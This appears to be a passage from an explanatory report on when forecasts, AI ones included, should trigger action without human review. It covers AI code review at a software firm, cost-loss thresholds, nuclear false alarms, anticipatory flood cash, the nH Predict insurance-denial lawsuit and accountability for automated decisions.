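The most detailed evidence of approval by default comes from software development. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the company's records of 196,212 proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before they take effect. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the average workload per reviewer roughly doubled.

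The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company eventually began approving some changes automatically. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational, also warns that too many changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

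Code quality did not obviously decline at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps human review had caught few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects and maintenance problems, so harm may appear later. Their results are evidence against the assumption that less human review must quickly cause harm.

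#### Using scarce reviewers better

An institution that cannot hire more reviewers can still send each case to the person most likely to get it right. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested software that assigns possible fraud cases while respecting each analyst's workload limit. The software reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. But the analysts were simulated, and real ones may tire or change how they work.

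The institution can also limit how many cases arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) favours this but notes that choosing which cases to admit is difficult. If AI chooses, its mistakes carry over, and if people choose, they use up the time the limit was meant to save. A crude limit avoids this problem. For example, the chain could forecast each product every other day. Flags would then average 60 a day, which four buyers could clear. The forecasts would be up to a day older, but that probably matters little for kettles.

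### When review before action is worth its cost

Review before action pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of delay + reviewer's cost.

Suppose 5% of the chain's flagged orders are wrong, buyers catch 60% of the wrong ones, and each wrong order that goes through loses $20,000. Reviewing an order then prevents an average loss of 5% × 60% × $20,000 = $600. If review delays the order by two hours, each hour loses $150 in sales, and the buyer's time costs $40, review costs $340 and is worthwhile. For heaters during a cold spell, each hour of delay might lose $400 in sales. Review would then cost $840, so the chain should send the order without waiting.

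With a two-hour delay, review costs more than it saves if each hour of delay costs more than $280. At $150 an hour, the break-even delay is about three hours and 45 minutes, which even a small backlog can exceed. The four buyers together clear 12 orders an hour, so by the second morning, the 48 left over from the first day make the next order wait four working hours, and reviewing it costs more than it saves.

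The share of errors that reviewers catch is easy to overestimate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. If the chain's buyers catch 30% of wrong orders instead of 60%, review saves $300 and no longer covers its $340 cost. Planting errors and counting how many the buyers catch gives a better estimate than asking them.

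Reviewers also block some correct orders. If they block 2% of them, at a cost of $5,000 each, the chain loses another $95 per review on average. The calculation should count only losses that a later check could not recover. If the chain can recover $15,000 of the $20,000 by returning surplus stock, checking first protects only the remaining $5,000. Checking first is then worth $150 per order, so the chain should send the order and check it afterwards.

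An average loss can also mislead, because most wrong orders might cost a few hundred dollars while one in a hundred costs a million. In that case, the chain should hold for review only the orders that could cause very large losses, which also shortens the queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring approval for cases above a certain value and for those affecting vulnerable groups, with lighter monitoring for the rest.

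The result also depends on whose losses the institution counts. When an insurer wrongly denies a $350 claim, the patient loses the money and the insurer keeps it. So review can lose the insurer money and still be worth its cost once the patient's loss is included.

### When waiting causes the harm

The strongest objection to reviewing a forecast before acting on it is that delay can kill people. On the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest rain warning for the province of Valencia. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to phones until after 8:00 p.m., when floods had already hit several towns. More than 200 people died. An alert that afternoon could have kept some people out of their cars and underground garages, though even an automatic alert would not have saved everyone. The government did not spend the hours before its alert on one careful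 review.

Earthquakes leave even less time. ShakeAlert detects an earthquake that has already begun and is designed to give people a few seconds' notice before the shaking reaches them. A ten-second check by a person could use up the whole warning. In the formula, the loss from delay is enormous and the loss from one false alarm is usually small, although people may start to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones. After the mistake in Nevada, USGS said it would improve the software's safeguards while still requiring extremely rapid alerts.

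Institutions can decide before an event how they will respond to a forecast. For example, a flood authority can decide during a dry summer which forecast will trigger an evacuation and who will order it. The Dutch planning agency in Zhu's textbook did something similar over a longer time scale, tying major infrastructure commitments to risk thresholds instead of reopening the debate at every meeting. Deciding in advance saves time when events resemble what the planners expected, but some errors are hard to foresee.

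In nuclear early warning, the attacker determines how much time there is to review a warning. Early-warning systems detect attacks that appear to have begun and do not forecast in the usual sense, but officers still have to decide whether to believe them. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Once officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land.

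On 9 November 1979, American warning displays showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. They could review the warnings within minutes because the sensors did not depend on the part that had failed.

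Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, had less information. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, and ground radar could not yet confirm or rule them out. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning partly that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and the system had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. But he later admitted he had not been certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on as real.

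Neither government could slow the missiles, but a government can reduce its need to decide before they land by keeping submarines that could still retaliate after an attack. Its leaders can then wait for proof that the attack is real.

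## Deciding in advance which forecasts may trigger action

An institution that settles its response to a forecast in advance has to decide how high the forecast must be before software acts on it and which actions the software may take without human approval.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the kettle chain keeps stock in a riverside warehouse. When a flood threatens, staff can move the stock upstairs for $20,000. If they leave it and the river floods, the chain loses $100,000. On average, leaving it costs $100,000 times the chance of a flood, which is $10,000 at 10% and $30,000 at 30%. The two choices cost the same at 20%, so the chain should move the stock whenever the chance is higher than that.

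If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, and the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL > C, or p > C/L. Weather forecasters have used this rule for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 3% for drying raisins, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. If each hazard had a 5% probability, it would therefore be worth covering the raisins but not gritting the roads.

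A weather service can't choose one threshold that suits all users. Richardson tested five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost/loss ratio of about 30% up to 40% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users with ratios below 20% or above 60% gained nothing from it. When each user received a probability and acted at their own threshold, a much wider range of users benefited.

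Anyone who inherits a threshold without an explanation can also use the rule to check it. The kettle shop's 10% makes sense if running out costs ten times as much as ordering early. If running out loses a $15 profit and ordering early costs $3 in storage, the threshold should be 20%.

L is the loss that the action prevents, which may be less than the total damage. If the stairs are slow and staff can save only half the stock, L falls to $50,000 and the threshold rises to 40%.

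### What a miscalibrated forecast costs at scale

The rule assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose that floods given a 30% chance happen only 15% of the time. Moving the stock then costs $20,000 and prevents an average loss of $15,000, so the chain loses an average of $5,000 each time it acts, although it expects to gain $10,000.

A single warehouse that moves its stock twice a year would lose $10,000 a year, but a storage company that automated the rule at hundreds of warehouses could soon take 1,000 such actions and lose $5 million. The software would make the same mistake at every warehouse, whereas hundreds of managers judging the river for themselves would make different mistakes, with some being too cautious and others too bold.

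The company could catch the error much earlier. After 100 actions, it would expect about 30 floods but see only about 15. If the floods were independent, a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the company could stop after losing $500,000. But one storm can flood fifty warehouses, and then 100 actions provide much less evidence. Once the company knows the true rate, it can relabel the 30% forecasts as 15%, which puts them below the threshold.

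Forecast probabilities that are too low are harder to notice. If floods forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time, the software does nothing and the company forgoes an average of $10,000 each time. A log of actions would omit these cases, so the company also needs to keep the forecasts that triggered nothing.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Some actions should wait for a person to review them, even when the forecast is good and the threshold is right. The institution can sort its actions by whether it can undo them, how much harm a mistake would do, and who would bear that harm.

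| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Ordering 46 kettles that the supplier will take back | The chain can undo the order, and any loss is small and its own |
| Automatic with later review | Moving warehouse stock upstairs | The chain can't recover the $20,000, but the loss is limited and delay could cost more |
| Human approval first | Stopping a family's benefit payments because software forecasts fraud | A mistake could do serious harm to people who had no say in the rule |

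Stopping a benefit is not fully reversible, because the agency can pay the arrears later but cannot undo an eviction. An action can also stop being reversible, as the kettle order does when the supplier stops accepting cancellations. And the chain may be unable to return a thousand orders at once even if it could return any one of them, which is one reason to cap the number of automatic actions.

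The threshold also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a river authority pays $20,000 to put up a flood barrier that prevents $100,000 of damage, $95,000 of it to residents and $5,000 to the authority. If the authority counts only its own losses, the barrier costs four times what it saves, so the authority should never put it up. If it counts everyone's losses, the threshold is a 20% chance of flooding.

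Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants human approval for all consequential decisions. At a conference in June 2026, she argued that prediction should take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgement before anyone deploys a response (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). That suits most evacuations and benefit decisions, but not an earthquake alert that gives people a few seconds' notice. Where waiting for approval would defeat the purpose, people have to approve the rule that triggers the action in advance, test it more strictly and review each use afterwards. An agency shouldn't claim this exception merely because it has a backlog, since a benefit payment can usually continue while someone checks the case.

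### What to do when forecasts disagree

Suppose one model gives a 35% chance of a flood and another gives 60%. Both are above the warehouse's 20% threshold, so staff should move the stock, and the modellers can look into the difference later. If the second model instead gave 12%, which is below the threshold, the disagreement would affect the decision.

The chain can decide in advance how to handle such a disagreement. It could act if either forecast exceeds 20%, which will catch more floods but cause more false alarms. It could require both to exceed 20%, which will cause fewer false alarms but miss more floods. It could average them, which here gives 23.5%, enough to move the stock, although an average makes most sense when both models have similar records. Or it could send the case to a person. Zhu treats disagreement as information about the models' assumptions and warns against assuming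 the highest forecast is right.

How to handle disagreement between models can depend on the class of action. For kettle orders, averaging the forecasts is enough. If the models disagree about a family's benefit, the agency should send the case to someone who can find out why before stopping payment. For a flood, the rule also needs a default in case nobody answers the phone. With $100,000 at stake against $20,000, the default should probably be to move the stock.

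Agreement can mislead too. Two models that use the same faulty rain gauge may both give 5%.

### Writing the rule down

For the warehouse, the chain might fill in Zhu's decision-rule template as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Forecast chance that the river reaches the warehouse floor within 72 hours |
| Threshold | 20% |
| Duration | Two consecutive forecasts, six hours apart |
| Action | Night staff move all ground-floor stock upstairs |
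| Owner | Head of warehousing |
| Review date | 1 September each year, before the flood season |

The duration requirement keeps staff from moving the stock because of one bad reading, but it delays the move by six hours. If moving everything takes ten hours, the chain can still finish well within the 72 hours. On a small river that can rise in five hours, the chain would have to act on the first forecast.

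The action has to be specific enough for staff to start it at 3:00 a.m. without calling anyone. This requires deciding beforehand who has the keys, where the stock goes and which budget pays for the overtime. The owner's name matters because somebody has to defend the 20% figure if it turns out to be wrong.

### Humanitarian cash before a flood

Aid agencies have the most experience of deciding before a disaster which forecasts may trigger action. They usually raise and distribute money after a disaster. Under an approach called anticipatory action, they agree beforehand on the forecast that will trigger a response, what they will do, and a source of money they can draw on at once.

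#### The 2020 floods in Bangladesh

In July 2020, the United Nations World Food Programme sent cash to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River just before and during severe floods. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how agencies used two triggers.

The first trigger was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed a one-in-five-year level for three consecutive days. Forecasts reached that level on 4 July. WFP then began telephoning households on existing aid lists to check their details, which would have cost little if the flood had not come. The second trigger was a forecast, five days ahead, of a water level of 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Forecasts reached it on 11 July, which committed WFP to pay. The first payments went out on 14 July, and more than half the households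 received theirs that day. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, with support from Germany and Korea, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*.

Each household received 4,500 taka, about $53, enough for roughly two weeks of food. On average, the cash arrived seven days before the water peaked locally. In the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

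The trigger replaced the debate over whether to pay, but people still did much of the work in those ten days, including telephoning tens of thousands of households. WFP had time to contract only one of the country's 16 mobile-payment companies, so households without a working account at that company got nothing.

That exclusion gave the researchers a comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks later, they surveyed 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 on the same lists that missed out because of their accounts. Among households with children, 84% of those selected for cash had given the children at least three meals the day before, compared with 80% of the others. Life satisfaction was 2.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.0. About 21% had moved their livestock to safety before the flood peaked, compared with 17%. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, 29% of the households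 without cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during it. The rate was 62% lower among those selected for cash.

Pople and colleagues did not randomise who received the money, and they had no survey from before the flood. Recipients and the comparison group looked similar apart from a small difference in schooling, but people who keep a payment account active may differ in other ways. The cash may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group recalled receiving a warning.

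The study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that paying before a flood is better than paying promptly afterwards. The researchers also tested whether households did better when they received the money earlier relative to their local flood peak. An earlier abstract by Pople and colleagues presented a benefit from each extra day as a finding. In the published version, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and they call it exploratory.

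#### Early cash against late cash in Nigeria

A 2022 trial in northeast Nigeria made that comparison directly. Researchers randomly divided 1,450 households in six flood-prone communities into two equal groups and gave each household about $400 (International Rescue Committee, *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*, 2023). One group received the money in late July, when forecasts and river levels crossed the agreed thresholds, and the other on 7 November, after the flood. Both groups received warnings.

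Households that were paid early did more to prepare, such as harvesting crops before the water came, and invested more in livestock and farm equipment. They were also less likely to sell assets, borrow or cut meals to get by. But in December the two groups did not differ significantly in food security, spending or well-being.

The timing of the late payment complicates both results. The payment arrived about two months later than planned because of a long flood season and poor access, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Early cash was therefore compared with unusually late cash, which probably made early cash look better. But the late group received $400 only about a month before the final survey, which may have hidden an earlier difference in food security. A fairer test would pay the second group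 within days of the flood and survey both groups several times.

#### Triggers that use AI forecasts

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, used forecasts from Google's AI system Flood Hub to time payments in Nigeria's Kogi state in 2024. Its trigger was a forecast that at least 20% of a community's land would flood. The 20% is a share of land, not a probability, so the cost-loss rule does not produce it directly. Staff checked the forecasts every day and compared them with water levels that residents reported.

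GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that 3,250 people were paid between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. The post's summary gives a higher figure of over 4,600 people paid before the peak, which doesn't match these details. GiveDirectly paused payments in two areas to resolve doubts about identities, and paid another 1,400 people on 24 October, three days after the peak. The checks may have prevented fraud, but the delay meant those people could not use the money before the flood peaked.

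Floods hit all 53 communities that GiveDirectly selected, which is good evidence that it chose the right places. This is weaker evidence for the AI forecasts, because GiveDirectly had chosen those communities months earlier for their history of flooding. GiveDirectly also reports that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled, but it had no comparison group and had sent a second, larger payment to help them recover.

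Other agencies are adopting similar tools. The International Rescue Committee planned to use Flood Hub in its own Nigerian programme, according to The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024). In allAfrica's November 2025 interview *COP30*, a WFP representative described using AI in Eastern Africa to sharpen satellite images for rainfall forecasts. GiveDirectly claims that its approach was faster, cheaper and more precise than GloFAS, a widely used flood-forecasting system, but its post describes no side-by-side test, so the size of any gain from using AI is still unknown.

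Anticipatory action has grown quickly. The Anticipation Hub reports that agencies activated their plans 47 times in 2022 and 146 times in 2025, with the 2025 activations spanning 54 countries and involving almost $120 million. The Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) bases its headline figure on the agencies' own data and reports that early warnings covered many more people. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, estimates in *Anticipatory Action* (2025) that acting early in southern Africa's 2023–24 drought brought a 30% net benefit over the traditional response.

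#### False and missed triggers

If WFP pays and no flood comes, the money still goes to poor households, most of whom will spend it on food. Pople and colleagues therefore argue that a false trigger is less wasteful than it sounds. The cost-loss rule can account for this. If acting gains G when the event happens and wastes W when it doesn't, acting is worthwhile when p > W/(G + W). For the warehouse, W is $20,000 and G is $80,000, so the threshold is again 20%.

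Suppose that each $100 an agency pays early does $160 worth of good if a flood comes and $60 worth if it doesn't, while holding the money for later would do $100 worth. G is then $60 and W is $40, so the agency should pay early when the chance of a flood exceeds 40%. If paying early did no good without a flood, W would be $100 and the threshold would be 62.5%.

When a flood doesn't set off the trigger, households get nothing until ordinary aid arrives. In its 2022 pilot in Kogi, GiveDirectly was set up to pay only after major flooding had begun. In 2024, it credited residents with helping to catch early floods that the AI forecasts alone might have missed. Readings from a single measuring station can also fail to match conditions in the villages around it. Forecasts put the Jamuna's peak at the central gauge on 17 July 2020, but the most common local peak date was 22 July, and some villages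 peaked in August. An agency needs a fallback, such as money for places that flood without setting off the trigger.

### Hidden judgements and old thresholds

Critics of fixed triggers can point out that setting a number such as 20.35 metres involves choosing whom to help, even though the number looks technical. A Jamuna flood of 20.2 metres would release no cash, despite being well above the danger level. The agencies may have been right to save a limited budget for worse floods, but hydrology alone can't determine that. GiveDirectly acknowledges a similar choice in its own trigger. Paying by area is fast, but some better-off people in a flooded zone receive cash, while poor people who have already moved to higher ground may lose crops and receive none.

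The cost-loss rule requires a judgement about the price of every loss, including deaths. It also assumes that the user cares only about the average result. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt a small firm, the firm might reasonably treat it as a $400,000 loss and act at a probability of 5% instead of 20%.

Thresholds also go out of date. Suppose overtime pay rises until moving the warehouse stock costs $30,000, and the chain now keeps less stock there, so it has only $60,000 to lose. The threshold should now be 50%. If nobody updates the old threshold of 20%, a 25% forecast will still trigger the move, at an average loss of $15,000 each time. A one-in-five-year flood level can also become outdated as the climate or the riverbed changes.

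An institution can reduce both problems by giving each threshold an expiry date and publishing the threshold with the figures behind it. Residents near the river authority's barrier could then see whether the authority had counted their $95,000, and object before the flood season. When the threshold expired, someone would have to work out C and L again. Without the trigger, an official would still have to make the same value judgement on the night, with less time.

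Publishing a threshold may lead people to try to qualify. After GiveDirectly announced who was eligible, 38,000 people enrolled, but only 18,000 of them gave an address in the eligible areas. An expiry date does not guarantee a review, because a committee can renew the threshold without redoing the calculations behind it. The studies in Bangladesh and Nigeria tested early cash payments, so they provide no evidence on whether published thresholds or expiry dates lead to better decisions.

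The expiry date should fall outside the flood season, and the rule should state what happens if nobody renews it. If the warehouse rule lapsed, for example, the software could keep sending its forecasts to the head of warehousing, who would decide each time whether to move the stock.

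## Assigning responsibility for the forecast, the threshold and the action

The head of warehousing can answer for the flood rule if she knows why the threshold is 20% and has the power to change it. In many pipelines, no one has both that knowledge and that power. An outside company may build the model, a committee may set the threshold, and a clerk who has never dealt with either may carry out the action.

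### How responsibility gets lost

The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined the problem of many hands among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats people who objected the same as people who pushed the decision through.

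The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. She also identified three other obstacles to accountability. Engineers regard bugs as inevitable, so nobody answers for any particular bug. People blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for the damage they cause.

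Better records would help with all of these, but not with the problem that Andreas Matthias raised in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after its release may develop rules that its makers could not have predicted. If it then causes harm, Matthias argued, neither the maker nor the operator can fairly be blamed.

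Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examined accidents such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame went to the operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company that built it.

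### The nH Predict case

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of three days. Private insurers run an alternative called Medicare Advantage, and many of them hire naviHealth to manage this care. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need to stay and produce a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

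Much of the public evidence about the tool comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

#### Payment that stopped on the forecast date

In 2019, the nH Predict algorithm forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day forecast in concluding that she no longer qualified for care.

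Walter spent her life savings while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth at the time.

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, was the insurer in a similar case a year later. The tool forecast that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need to stay 15 days. A couple of days after that period ended, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she received notice that payment had stopped. She still could not put weight on the leg. She stayed nearly three months and owed almost $40,000 until a judge ordered full payment. Both women had lawyers or advocates who contested the denials, so their cases can't show how often this happened.

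A forecast of 16.6 days is a poor deadline because it is an average for similar patients. Suppose recovery times follow a bell curve with a mean of 17 days and a standard deviation of 5 days. Half the patients will still need care on day 17. If another day of care costs $400 and sending home someone who still needs it causes $4,000 of harm, then under the cost-loss rule the insurer should pay for another day as long as the chance that the patient needs it is above 10%. That chance stays above 10% until a little over 23 days (17 + 1.28 × 5). An insurer that stops paying on day 17 has in effect chosen a threshold of 50%. It may never have discussed that threshold, because the software presents the date as a forecast.

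Having a clinician examine the patient on day 17 would be better than even the 23-day limit. The average may also reflect factors other than recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that past patients often left because they could no longer pay. A model trained on their records treats those stays as normal in length.

#### Targets for matching the forecast

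NaviHealth's case managers collect the medical records, run the software and recommend either more care or a denial. A company physician makes the final decision. Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 the company's target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If ten patients each had a forecast of 17 days, they could stay 171.7 days in total. If one caught pneumonia and needed 30 days, the other nine would have to leave a total of about 11 days early for the group to meet the target. A case manager who got that patient the right amount of care could therefore miss the target.

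Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including this target and paperwork deadlines. She had got used to telling angry families that she was only a messenger. Another case manager had 27 patients, and 40 during one busy week. In 2021, when staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

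A naviHealth spokesperson told the reporters that the 1% figure used company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson said supervisors looked into the reasons if someone missed it, but did not apply it to individual patients. A senior manager said they were unaware of the complaint that one physician did not read every document in a case, and that the company trained its physicians to do so.

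#### What the companies and the plaintiffs claim

NaviHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan a patient's discharge, and told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). UnitedHealth told STAT that medical directors make all adverse decisions, using Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan declined to discuss Walter's case, citing privacy law.

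The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used nH Predict in place of the clinician review it had promised. Their lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members therefore overpaid for their insurance.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Even if a physician signs every denial, the forecast can determine when a case reaches her and how hard the case manager argues for more time. Several former employees found the software helpful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how managers used it. But the company's claim that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions is hard to reconcile with Walter's records, in which a medical director used the forecast as a reason.

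#### How often patients won on appeal

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. News reports and social media posts have presented the first figure as a "90% error rate" for the tool. Out of 10,000 denials, those percentages would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 9,980 denials, so we can infer almost nothing about them from these figures. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is lower than 90%. The sickest patients may also be too ill to appeal, so some of the worst errors may never be counted.

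The 0.2% figure is uncertain. Case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors were worried about rising appeals, which had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first months of 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of advance approval in 2023, though that figure covers all kinds of care. The newsletter also says federal investigators found that insurers reversed 97% of the denials that were appealed when naviHealth had processed the request. That rate is close to the complaint's figure but has the same weakness.

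An insurer could find the real error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy when Ross and Herman investigated it.

#### The lawsuit so far

The estate of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, and another family sued in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The suit alleges that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm ended his coverage, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

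In February 2025, a judge dismissed several legal claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The case therefore depends on whether the company kept that promise. The court could find that it did even if nH Predict's forecasts were poor.

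The plaintiffs then had to ask the court to make UnitedHealth name the people involved. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to identify the people who developed nH Predict and the members of its internal AI Review Board. It did not require the company to hand over the source code or the data. UnitedHealth had objected to naming everyone involved in notices that ended coverage, because there were thousands of them.

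The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company brought in naviHealth's staff and software together, so the increase doesn't show how much effect the forecasts had. The judge left for later in the case the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

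On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let the companies add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The new defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 4 September, UnitedHealth Group acknowledged in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken's care after the denial was not covered, but denied any liability. By late September, the court had neither certified a class, which would let the families sue on behalf of other members, nor ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

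### Whether the case contains a responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny that automation creates a special responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017) that ordinary moral ideas already cover these cases. Someone who took an unreasonable risk by using a machine is responsible for the harm. If nobody could reasonably have known of the risk, the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that responsibility includes more than deserving blame, so people can still demand an explanation and insist on changes when nobody is at fault.

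The nH Predict case supports them on blame. Anyone could have known that many patients would need longer than average without predicting the software's forecast for Walter. People chose the 1% target, and physicians signed the denials. Matthias's worry about unpredictable learning machines hardly arises here, and would apply better to a pipeline that rewrites its own model every night.

But each person in the chain might have a fair excuse. The modeller reported the average honestly, and the manager who set the target allowed individual exceptions. The case manager feared losing her job, and the physician relied on the file he had. Köhler and colleagues could reply that the company took the unreasonable risk by combining these parts, which seems right. That reply would justify making UnitedHealth pay if the plaintiffs prove their case, but it would not identify who should have changed the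 target.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that participants in the debate have conflated several problems. They distinguish four gaps, which can occur even with software that does not learn.

| Gap | What is missing | The nH Predict case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame for the harm | Probably no gap if the reported facts are right, since people chose the targets and signed the denials |
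| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to those they affected | Families and nursing homes reported that staff could not or would not explain denials |
| Public accountability | A way for the public to make institutions explain themselves | Courts can demand answers, but the plaintiffs waited more than two years for an order to name the developers |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm and are able to | Former case managers tried to extend stays and say their managers discouraged them |

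The last three gaps are compatible with Köhler and Tigard's view that someone is responsible. Walter's insurer eventually lost, but by then she had spent her savings. An institution that wants to avoid this has to decide who is responsible for the forecast, the threshold and the action before anything goes wrong.

Elish's idea only partly fits the case. Lynch took abuse from families over decisions she didn't make, but the lawsuit names the companies, not their case managers. The company's physicians are more exposed to blame. If UnitedHealth maintains that medical directors make every adverse decision, and their reviews are found inadequate, they could be blamed even for a workload and a target that others set.

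Nissenbaum suggested strict liability for software, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. That would have helped Walter, who needed money more than he needed someone to blame. It also gives the producer a reason to find the fault on its own.

### Writing an ownership table

Suppose an insurer wants to use length-of-stay forecasts responsibly. Its software forecasts the chance that a patient still needs nursing care and, when that chance falls below 10%, sends the case to a physician, who examines the evidence and may stop payment. The insurer keeps a table that lists an owner for each part of this process. In practice, each row would contain the owner's name, a deputy's name and a job title.

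| Part | Owner | Answers for | Can do without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Head of patient records | Whether the records are complete and reflect recovery | Withdraw a faulty source |
| Model | Head of forecasting | Whether the 10% is accurate for each type of patient | Return to the previous version |
| Threshold | Chief medical officer | Why cases go to a physician at 10% | Lower or suspend the threshold |
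| Action | Physician who signs | Stopping this patient's payment | Continue payment |
| Override | Head of case management | Whether staff can depart from the forecast | Extend a stay |
| Stop switch | Duty operations manager | Halting denials when something goes wrong | Halt all denials at any hour |
| Review | Head of internal audit | Checking a sample of denials, including those nobody appealed | See any file and report to the board |

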